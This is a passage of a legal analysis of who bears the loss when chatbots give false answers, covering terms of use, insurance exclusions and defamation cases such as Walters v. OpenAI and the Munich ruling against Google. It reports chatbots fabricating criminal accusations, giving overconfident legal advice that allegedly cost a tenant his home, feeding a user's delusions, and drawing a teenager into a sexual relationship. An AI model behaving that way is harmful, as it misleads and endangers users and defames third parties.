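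Courts could make proof easier without adopting strict liability. In copyright cases, the Supreme People's Court's document allows judges to require a developer that denies infringement to produce records of its training data and the model's operation. A similar rule for false answers would help the student. *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (Zhu, 2026) goes further and proposes presuming fault when the defendant processes personal information, so that the provider would have to prove it had been careful. But the proposal concerns false information about people, so it would not help someone misled about a campus.

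### The provider that lost in Nanjing

In June 2026, MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reported that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had found a provider liable for false information that damaged a person's reputation. The court did not impose strict liability. The case may be the one in OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. That entry describes a court ordering the search company Baidu to apologise after its AI falsely stated that a lawyer had been convicted.

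The Nanjing result is compatible with the Hangzhou ruling. Reputation is a personality right, so the victim does not face the special obstacle to claims for pure economic loss. The victim also need not have believed the statement, because the harm comes from other people reading it. A notice telling users to check the answers gives the victim little protection, since he or she cannot make those readers check.

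The Supreme People's Court's document adds that a provider may be liable if it receives proper notice of content that violates someone's personality rights and does not act promptly. Liang had complained only to the chatbot before suing, so his complaint may not have reached anyone at the company. The rule would not have applied even if he had complained to its staff, because false information about a campus violates nobody's personality rights. A person whose personality rights are violated by a chatbot's output can therefore have a stronger claim against the provider than a user who relied on false information, even if that person has never used the chatbot.

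### The Danish tenant who stopped paying rent

Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Danish man, says he did act on a chatbot's answer and lost his home. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 2 November 2026 (Thorsen, 2026, *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction*). His landlord had asked him to remove one of his two dogs from the flat, and Elmfelt believed the property company owed him money. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly told him he could withhold rent without losing the flat, and drafted a letter telling the landlord he would stop paying.

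Tech Times UK's *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (2026) quotes one of the alleged assurances: "You will not end up on the street. Legally impossible." Elmfelt withheld three months' rent, and the landlord took legal action. After his eviction in June 2026, he reportedly slept outdoors for several weeks, and he now lives in a cabin at a campsite.

The Californian court does not have to follow the Hangzhou reasoning, but if Elmfelt's account is true, he could prove much more than the user in the Hangzhou case. He has a serious loss, and the letter links it to ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI could still argue that he might have withheld the rent anyway because he thought the landlord owed him money. It could add that the landlord's legal action warned him that the advice might be wrong.

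Elmfelt's case is also stronger than Liang's on fault. Withholding rent plainly affects a person's home and money, so the Hangzhou court would probably have expected a specific warning. Elmfelt alleges that ChatGPT instead described its advice as "100% settled Danish tenancy law".

The rent advice is only part of the lawsuit. Elmfelt's lawyers say he exchanged more than 41,000 messages with ChatGPT over at least 641 hours, and that it encouraged him to believe he and the chatbot were developing AI products worth billions of dollars. These exchanges support the argument that OpenAI should have detected a problem, and could provide far more evidence than Moffatt's screenshot. But they also make it harder to isolate the effect of the rent advice.

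An OpenAI spokesperson said the company designs its safeguards to recognise distress and direct users to real-world help. This addresses the allegations about Elmfelt's state of mind more than the advice on tenancy law. No court has yet ruled on his claims. He is seeking unspecified damages and an order requiring OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, including those against misleading legal advice. Like the Hamm order against the clinic, this order would protect future users, but only damages would compensate Elmfelt for losing his home.

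## How terms of use and insurance policies move the loss

Anyone who opens an account with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini accepts a standard contract that leaves the user with most of the loss from a wrong answer. A business that builds its own chatbot on one of these models accepts a similar contract, and its insurer may not cover the loss, because American insurers have had standard clauses since January 2026 that let them refuse such claims.

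### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to check every answer for accuracy before using or sharing it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) add that a false answer may look accurate because it is detailed. Google (2026) applies its general terms, which also cover Search and Maps.

Consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) get different contracts. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and Google's regional terms do not cap what a consumer can recover, but Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the same region still do.

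| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy warning | Answers may not reflect real people, places or facts | Answers may be wrong even if they look right | No promise of accuracy or reliability |
| User's duty to check | Evaluate every answer, with human review where appropriate | Confirm every answer independently | Do not rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice |
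| Warranty in the US | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is"), unless additional terms provide one |
| Liability cap, US consumers | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Where US consumers can claim | Arbitration or small claims court | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
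| Class actions in the US | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Who must indemnify the company in the US | Businesses | All users, including consumers | Businesses, for unlawful use or breach of the terms |
| Liability cap, EEA consumers | None | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater, except where unlawful | None |

In arbitration, an arbitrator decides a dispute in private instead of a judge deciding it in court. A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together and share the cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under Anthropic's indemnity, a person who repeats Claude's false statement about a delivery firm might have to pay Anthropic's legal fees if the firm sues Anthropic.

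The duty to check is hardest to meet when the chatbot acts on its own. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for whatever its agents do for them, including purchases. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user is supposed to notice and raise it with the bank or payment provider. Anthropic likewise makes users responsible for all of Claude's actions and warns that they may not go as the user intended.

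### What a $5,000 loss is worth under the terms

Suppose an American consumer pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it for the last day to cancel a holiday. The chatbot gives a date a week too late, and the consumer loses a $5,000 deposit. The most the provider would have to pay depends on how long the consumer has subscribed.

| Provider | After two months ($40 paid) | After a year ($240 paid) |
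|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120 |
| Google | $200 | $240 |

The consumer could therefore recover at most about 5% of the loss, and probably nothing. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, and would argue that the lost deposit is one because it resulted from what the consumer did with the answer. Anthropic excludes direct losses as well. Google accepts liability only for breaking its own terms, which don't promise accurate answers.

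A claim against OpenAI begins with an online form and up to 60 days of informal negotiation. After that, either side can start arbitration, by video if possible. OpenAI will not ask for its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous, so the consumer risks mainly the filing fee and the time. A consumer who spent ten hours on the claim and won the maximum of $240 would earn $24 an hour, and a single hour with a lawyer would probably cost more than the award.

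Small claims court is simpler. In California, filing a $5,000 claim costs $50, and the parties generally appear without lawyers. OpenAI's terms exempt small claims from arbitration but send most court cases to San Francisco, so it is unclear whether a consumer in Ohio could use the local small claims court. Anthropic's and Google's customers have to sue in California. The liability caps would also apply in small claims court unless the judge found them invalid.

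Users can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause within 30 days of opening an account, but few people are thinking about a lawsuit then. Those who don't opt out cannot join a class action, though they can still file many separate arbitrations through the same lawyers. This tactic has put pressure on companies in other industries because the company usually pays most of the fees for each case. OpenAI limits that pressure by grouping 25 or more similar claims into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch, so a thousand claims would become twenty proceedings. Batching also saves the claimants money, but it makes refusing to settle cheaper for OpenAI.

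A French consumer with the same loss would be in a better position. OpenAI promises Europeans "reasonable skill and care" and lets them sue in their own country under its law. Cross-border claims of up to €5,000 can go through a European small claims procedure, which is mostly in writing and does not require a lawyer. The consumer would still have to show that OpenAI had broken a duty.

One clause in OpenAI's European contract may help users. OpenAI declines responsibility for losses if it has acted with professional diligence, unless it broke the terms or the loss was "reasonably foreseeable" when the contract began. Read literally, the foreseeability exception covers many wrong answers, since OpenAI warns that they will occur. OpenAI could reply that the clause only limits liability that exists on other grounds. But EU law requires courts to read an ambiguous consumer contract in the consumer's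 favour, so the user's reading is at least arguable. Elmfelt, the Danish tenant, could argue this if these terms apply to him, although he chose to sue in San Francisco.

European users may also have trouble finding the right place to complain. OpenAI still refers them to the European Commission's Online Dispute Resolution platform, which no longer exists. Google (2026) removed its link to the platform in July for that reason.

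### Which clauses consumer law may strike out

Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes inappropriate limits on a consumer's rights when a business performs badly, and clauses that force consumers into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. The liability cap and arbitration clause in OpenAI's American terms would both be open to challenge, which probably explains why neither appears in its terms for European consumers.

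Anthropic's European liability cap is more open to legal challenge. Anthropic protects the cap by stating that it does not apply where limiting liability would be unlawful, and that consumers keep their rights to a service of satisfactory quality. But a consumer who reads that the maximum is €100 cannot easily tell when the exception applies, and may give up a valid claim. German courts generally do not uphold an unfair clause just because the company added "to the extent permitted by law".

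In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding its duty to provide a service with reasonable care, or from capping its liability below the price the consumer paid. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the UK, the company is responsible for foreseeable loss, up to the fees paid in the previous six months or £100, whichever is greater. If a customer paid £180 for a year's subscription eight months before the error, the cap would be £100, because they paid nothing in the last six months. The Act would probably override that cap, at least up to £180, and any higher cap would still have to be fair.

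American consumers have less protection. Since the Supreme Court decided *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* in 2011, companies have generally been able to combine arbitration with a ban on class actions. A court can refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, meaning one side had no real choice and the terms are extremely one-sided, but OpenAI can argue that its opt-out gave users a choice. California law does not let a company contract out of responsibility for fraud or deliberate harm, and usually not for gross negligence. In April 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that a company cannot cap damages for deliberate harm either. Giving a wrong cancellation date is unlikely to count as any of these, so the cap would probably still apply to the consumer who lost $5,000.

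Complaints about AI terms of use are easier to find than court rulings on them. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, had forced her family into arbitration after her son harmed himself. She said the company relied on a contract that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped liability at $100. The company denied having argued that its liability to her was limited to $100. Such contracts are weaker when the user is a minor, because American law generally allows minors to cancel the contracts they make.

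In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, for not warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026, after DeepSeek committed to more prominent warnings. These warnings make users more likely to know about the risk, but they also strengthen the company's position if a user later claims to have relied on an answer.

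Birhane (2026), of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's position. Birhane raised concerns about responsibility, liability and users' rights, and noted that people rarely understand such terms, although they are legally binding.

Invalid clauses can still save a company money, because a consumer has to know that a liability cap may be unlawful and be willing to challenge it. The company loses little by including one. The airline in *Moffatt* failed in a rarer way, by not producing the terms it had.

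### How the loss reaches the business that deploys the chatbot

The furniture shop from the earlier example cannot use the model provider's terms against its customers, because the customers never agreed to them. If the shop's chatbot promises a hundred customers that they can return their $1,200 made-to-order sofas, the shop may have to refund $120,000. It would then try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the model provider.

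ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automatically generated summary, describes a cap on OpenAI's liability equal to what the customer paid over the past twelve months, and binding arbitration for disputes. Access to a model costs little compared with the harm it can cause. If the vendor had paid OpenAI $3,000 in the past year, it could recover at most $3,000 of the $120,000, and only if it proved that OpenAI had broken the contract. Google caps its liability to European business users of its general services at €500 or 125% of a year's fees, whichever is greater.

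OpenAI promises to cover business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as copyright. The promise doesn't apply in several situations, such as when the customer modified the output or ignored OpenAI's safety features. The service terms contain no similar promise for wrong answers. The difference makes some sense because the provider chose the training data from which most copyright claims arise, whereas the loss from a false answer depends heavily on what the deployer uses the chatbot for. But the provider also controls how readily its model guesses, and under these terms it bears little of the resulting loss.

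Providers use contracts to pass the duty to check a system's output to their customers, who can pass it on in turn. An older version of Anthropic's business terms, archived in April 2024, required customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat nearly the same warning to the next customer. Each firm can then point to a clause that makes someone else responsible for checking, which leaves the duty with the final user, who cannot pass it on.

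### Insurers exclude generative AI

A deployer that cannot recover a loss from its suppliers may claim on its insurance. Most American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers injury to people, damage to property, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, including defamation. Claims for purely financial loss, such as the price of a sofa, usually need a separate errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's services.

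Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so a claim over a chatbot could be covered by default. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation. A narrower one removes only cover for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to policies for products and completed work.

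W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect company directors. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that time. Insurers choose whether to add these clauses to a policy, so the existence of the clauses does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

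Some policies reduce the cover instead of removing it. A Lockton broker told the same newspaper about one that paid up to $5 million in general but only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. The shop's $120,000 in refunds would be well within the general limit but nearly five times the AI limit.

Insurers worry most about losses that happen together. Fires in a thousand shops are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be each year. But a thousand shops that use the same model may all receive the same faulty update on the same day. An insurer would then face a thousand claims at once, after charging premiums based on only a few.

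An exclusion can leave the person harmed unable to collect damages they have won in court. If the chatbot falsely accuses the shop's former delivery firm of theft, the firm might win $300,000. A liability insurer would normally pay the shop's lawyers and, up to the policy's limit, the award, but with a generative AI exclusion it could refuse both. A shop with $50,000 in assets might then go bankrupt, and the delivery firm would have to share what was left with the shop's other creditors. The delivery firm would bear most of the loss, even though it never used the chatbot and the court had correctly held the shop responsible.

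### Cover for chatbot errors

Other insurers see the exclusions as an opportunity. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy that covers legal claims over AI tools that perform badly. The policy is underwritten by insurers in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla first assesses the model and its likely error rate. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy would cover losses caused by that decline.

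A policy that pays only when a chatbot performs worse than expected does not cover the errors the insurer already expected. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time is expected to get one answer in twenty wrong, and any of those errors can cost a customer $5,000. The deployer may be liable for that error even though the chatbot is performing as the insurer predicted. Armilla said that a loss like Air Canada's would have been covered if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, but nobody could have established that from the evidence in *Moffatt*. A deployer therefore needs to know whether its policy covers wrong answers in general or only a fall in accuracy.

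The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to its AIUC-1 standard. Firms that want cover for their AI agents undergo an audit and technical tests, including attempts to provoke false answers and data leaks. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and it also examines how each system works before insuring it.

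Meeting these demands would produce much of the evidence of reasonable care that Air Canada failed to give in *Moffatt*. A claimant's lawyer could also ask for a shop's test records, which might show that the shop had ignored a known problem.

Insurers could also reward safer systems with lower premiums. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year, and one in 10,000 leads to a successful claim of $1,000. The insurer expects to pay $10,000 a year in claims and charges that plus its expenses and profit. If better testing halves the errors, expected claims fall to $5,000, and an insurer that can verify the improvement can lower the premium by about that much. Any testing that costs less than the reduction saves the shop money. An uninsured shop would also save on claims, but because claims vary by chance, the savings might take years to appear. A lower premium is a certain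 saving that starts at the next renewal. An insurer also sees claims from many businesses and can learn which precautions work.

The reward depends on harmed users making claims. A father's complaint about a 44-franc phone bill rarely reaches the company's insurer, and policies usually have a deductible, an amount the business must pay before cover begins. Chatbots that cause thousands of small losses could therefore look safe to an insurer. Insurers have little claims history so far, and it goes out of date when providers replace their models every few months. Insurers may charge similar premiums for good and bad systems until they can tell them apart.

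Insurance can delay a business's efforts to put things right. Liability policies commonly forbid the business to admit liability or promise compensation without the insurer's consent, so a shop that would have apologised and refunded the sofa the same afternoon may tell the customer to wait while the insurer investigates. Insurers could avoid this delay by letting the shop settle small claims on its own, which would often cost less than investigating them.

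## False statements about other people: Walters v. OpenAI and the Munich ruling against Google

The delivery firm that the furniture shop's chatbot accused of theft never saw the chatbot, its warnings or its terms of use. Defamation law covers this kind of harm by protecting people and companies against false statements that damage their reputation. Telling one other person is generally enough to count as publishing the statement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim over an answer from ChatGPT. A year later a court in Munich upheld most of a similar claim over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. OpenAI and Google both argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check its answers, which the Georgia court accepted but the Munich court did not.

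### What ChatGPT told a journalist

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, notes that he already had the press release and a copy of the complaint, which sets out the foundation's claims.

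Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the full document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. After he tried the link twice more, ChatGPT made up a summary in which the complaint accused the foundation's treasurer of embezzling its money. The summary identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued.

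Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. In Walters's account, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, Riehl asked Alan Gottlieb of the foundation, who told him the claims were untrue. Riehl could check the answer more easily than most readers could because he had the original document and knew the people involved.

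### Why OpenAI won

Judge Tracie Cason let Walters v. OpenAI go ahead in January 2024, but on 19 May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each enough on its own to decide the case.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held first that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have read ChatGPT's output that way. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", he had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers, and ChatGPT had told him it could not open the document it then claimed to summarise.

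Every ChatGPT user receives the general disclaimers, but few have, like Riehl, just seen it respond that it cannot read the document in question. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman (2025) points out that if the disclaimers alone were enough to defeat a claim, no lawsuit of this type could succeed. The ruling does not go that far, because Cason relied on all the evidence together.

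Her reasoning still has a weakness. She wrote that a reasonable user would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it", but a reader who tries to verify an accusation has understood it as a factual claim and only doubts whether it is true. Defamation law does not usually excuse someone who repeats a rumour with a warning that it may be false. Riehl eventually disbelieved the answer, which is better evidence that it did not harm Walters than that it made no factual accusation against him.

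Walters also failed to prove fault. He had to show at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher in its position. He offered no evidence of what such a publisher would do, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce false answers industry-leading. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason as counting "robust and recurrent warnings" as part of the care OpenAI took. The warnings also helped OpenAI by changing what the answer meant.

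Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent facts. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability. Her answer is sound under Georgia law, but it lets the industry set the standard of care. Goldman observes that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets that standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not. The Hangzhou court's comparison with the market average has the same problem.

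Because Walters was a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the publisher knew the statement was false or probably false. His lawyers cited OpenAI's disclaimers as evidence, arguing that it was hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. Cason required awareness that the particular answer was probably false, and nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that. A company whose software writes millions of answers that no employee reads will seldom have such knowledge unless somebody complains.

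The last ground was damages. Walters admitted in sworn pretrial testimony that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for harm. Georgia law presumes some harm when a statement accuses a person of a crime, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He also could not claim punitive damages because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

Walters v. OpenAI is a poor test of the law because the false statement did no harm and its reader did not believe it, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The ruling still has supporters. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what chatbots tell them. A newspaper that printed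 a chatbot's accusation unchecked could still be liable. This argument works when a falsehood reaches the public through a journalist, who has a professional duty to check and can be sued, but not when the readers are customers who believe the answer, tell nobody and take their business elsewhere.

### Two publishers and another company's scam

Verlagshaus24 belongs to a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints. In January 2026, when someone typed its name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). According to the judgment of LG München I, the summary that appeared for that search on 20 January began with "Ja" (yes) and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, frequent name changes and demands for payment of bills that customers had already paid, and advised readers what to do. It also named GeraMond, a subsidiary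 that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. A second summary six days later added that the company invoiced customers on the basis of phone calls that had never taken place.

The first source listed was a law firm's article that was about a different business and did not mention either publisher. Google's AI had attributed that company's reputation to the publishers, much as the Hamm clinic's chatbot gave two doctors a title that may have belonged to their colleagues.

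On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter, with a copy by email, demanding a binding promise to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February a search still returned largely the same accusations. On 24 February, 22 days after the first complaint, Google asked for more information.

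The summary changed before the court ruled, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google said the summary had been revised through machine learning and argued that this met any duty to check. As in the clinic's case, the correction did not end the dispute, because Google never signed the promise and the court thought the algorithms might well produce the old text again. The court ruled on 28 May, almost four months after the first complaint.

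### Why the summary was Google's own statement

German law requires anyone who directly violates a person's reputation to stop, even if they are not at fault, and it protects companies in the same way. Search engine operators normally have a lighter duty. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that they have to act on a result only after someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. Operators have no contact with the people who write the web pages and cannot check every page, and without search engines people could find little on the internet.

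The Munich court found that these reasons did not apply to AI Overviews. The summary answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. More importantly, it contained statements that none of the linked pages made, including the supposed connection between the publishers and the other company. Google could have discovered this by comparing the summary with the pages it was based on, without contacting any outside author. The summaries are also not essential, because users can find information through the ordinary links. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked.

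For the same reason, Google could not use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that store other people's content. The court also distinguished the 2013 ruling on autocomplete, which the Hamm clinic had tried to use, because an AI Overview supplies an answer rather than suggesting a question.

The court's most persuasive argument is that treating the summary as somebody else's content would have left nobody accountable for an accusation that takes some research to disprove. Google would have had to act only on obvious violations, and the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never accused them of anything.

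The Munich court did not need to decide whether Google must examine a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. A victim who sues without complaining first may therefore face a harder case. Google could use software to find accusations that appear in none of the sources, but this check would miss a false accusation that a summary accurately repeats from an article.

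### "Users can check"

Google argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the information comes from other websites, and know that they should not trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check the statement and perhaps knew they should, but held that this did not excuse it, because a publisher is generally responsible for a false claim even if further research would show that it is false.

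German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. Many people read only the front page, so a false headline that makes complete sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The AI Overview also made complete sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to open the links. The court added that a summary nobody could rely on without reading every source would be of little use. The tribunal in *Moffatt* had reasoned similarly about Air Canada's customers.

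The defence that the user could have checked the answer is weaker in defamation than it was in *Moffatt*, because the person who could check is not the one harmed. An airline passenger who verifies a fare saves their own money. Someone looking for a magazine subscription who reads that a publisher runs a scam can easily choose another publisher, and has no reason to spend ten minutes checking the accusation. Even if nine hundred out of a thousand readers investigate it, a hundred potential customers still believe it.

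The defence makes more sense as evidence about harm. If the only reader disbelieved the statement, as Riehl did, it did the victim little harm. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, reaches a similar result for England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation and would struggle to do so if only one sceptical person had read the words. Tedone also expects it to become harder to assume that readers doubt AI as chatbots become more accurate and people rely on them at work. Readers are then more likely to believe the false accusations that chatbots still make, even though there are fewer of them.

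### What the publishers could not stop

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first was to ban the statement that they worked with a particular debt collection firm. Many honest businesses use debt collectors, so the statement was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. The publishers had to show that it was false, but their sworn statement did not mention the firm. The second was to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. Neither summary contained those words, and the court would not forbid a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

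Google had to show that the seriously damaging factual claims were true. It produced pages of bad reviews from customers who complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that anonymous reviews did not prove the accusations, and that complaints from unhappy subscribers were in any case not evidence that people had been tricked into subscribing unknowingly.

The court classified some of the accusations, such as "dubious business practices", as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than facts. It still ruled against them because they rested on the false connection with the other company. It also gave them less weight because an algorithm had produced them, so they did not express any person's conviction. If other courts follow this reasoning, an AI company will find it harder than a newspaper columnist to defend a harsh judgement about someone as free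 speech.

Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%. The publishers received no damages because these were interim proceedings, a fast procedure for stopping a harm, and they had asked only for an order. Connor, reporting for the German broadcaster DW, quotes a Google spokesperson who said the company invests heavily so that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate, and that it would appeal. The ruling was not yet final when Connor reported on it, but the order takes effect in the meantime. Under German law, interim cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so an appeal can go no further than the higher regional court. A decision for the whole country would require a full lawsuit.

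### How much of the difference is law

| | Walters v. OpenAI | The publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One journalist, who disproved the claim | Anyone who made the search |
| Warnings | Repeated disclaimers, and replies that ChatGPT could not read the document | A label that AI had written the summary; nothing about reliability, according to the court |
| Complaint before the lawsuit | None | By letter, email and online form |
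| Remedy sought | Damages | An order to stop |
| Proof of fault | Required | Not required |
| Proof of loss | Required, since he had admitted there was none | Not required |

Most of the difference comes from the law, and especially from what the claimants asked for. Walters lost on three grounds, and two of them, fault and damages, do not matter for a German injunction. A German court could have ruled for him without considering how carefully OpenAI had trained its model or whether he had lost any listeners. American courts are reluctant to prohibit speech, so defamation victims there mostly have to sue for damages and meet the requirements for them.

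The warnings explain much of the courts' disagreement about checking. If the Munich publishers had sued in Georgia, Google could not easily have argued that no reasonable reader would take the summary as fact, because it opened with a plain "yes" and gave no warning. A German court could not have said that the reader in Walters's case had no reason for doubt, since ChatGPT had given warnings. But it could still have held, as the Munich court did, that a false statement is not excused because the reader could disprove it. The two courts therefore disagree on the principle, though less sharply than the results suggest.

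The type of product matters less. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court had already issued an order against xAI because its chatbot Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Grok is a chatbot like ChatGPT, but its reply was public and so could reach far more people than Riehl's conversation.

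That same month, however, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused to act against an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. A doctors' association had argued under competition law that false medical information in the summary harmed its members, but the court found that the summary was not false when read as a whole.

### American cases with more at stake

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar panel installer with about 200 employees, says it has two things Walters lacked, readers who believed the answer and financial losses as a result. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the staff they had backed out after Google searches indicated that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though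 the state had never sued it.

The cancellations could be connected with Google only because those customers explained why they had cancelled. Customers who read the same thing before contacting Wolf River leave no cancelled contract, so the company cannot count or prove those losses. Wolf River sued in a state court in March 2025. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Haynes Boone, Google moved the case to federal court, and Wolf River's request to send it back was still pending in July.

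Two other cases have produced no public ruling on who is accountable for a chatbot's false accusation. Haynes Boone describes a case against Microsoft over a search answer that linked the claimant to a conviction for levying war against the United States. The court sent it to arbitration. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and settled within four months.

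Starbuck's second lawsuit, which has gone further, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and his source is the chatbot itself. Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that an AI tool can examine its own programming. That is generous to Starbuck, since Bard's account of itself is no more reliable than the excuses ChatGPT gave WildChat's users. The ruling is also weak evidence that Starbuck will win, since Walters survived a motion to dismiss too and lost sixteen months later.

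James Keene's claim against Google may test what happens after a company receives a complaint. Keene once worked undercover for the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One summary cited a Wikipedia article that he says made no such claim. The AI may have confused him with the prisoner whose trust he was sent to win.

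In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, let part of the case proceed. Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he told Google about them. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to argue, as OpenAI did, that nobody at the company could have known the answer was probably false.

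## Deaths after chatbot conversations: the suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Since October 2024, families in the United States have brought dozens of lawsuits alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide or other serious harm. Relatives often find the conversations on a phone or computer only after the user's death. Their claims depend on stored messages even more than *Moffatt* depended on a screenshot. No court has yet found the allegations in the cases below to be true.

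### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked to chatbots on Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character drew him into a sexual and romantic relationship and that his mental health collapsed. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where both men had previously worked.

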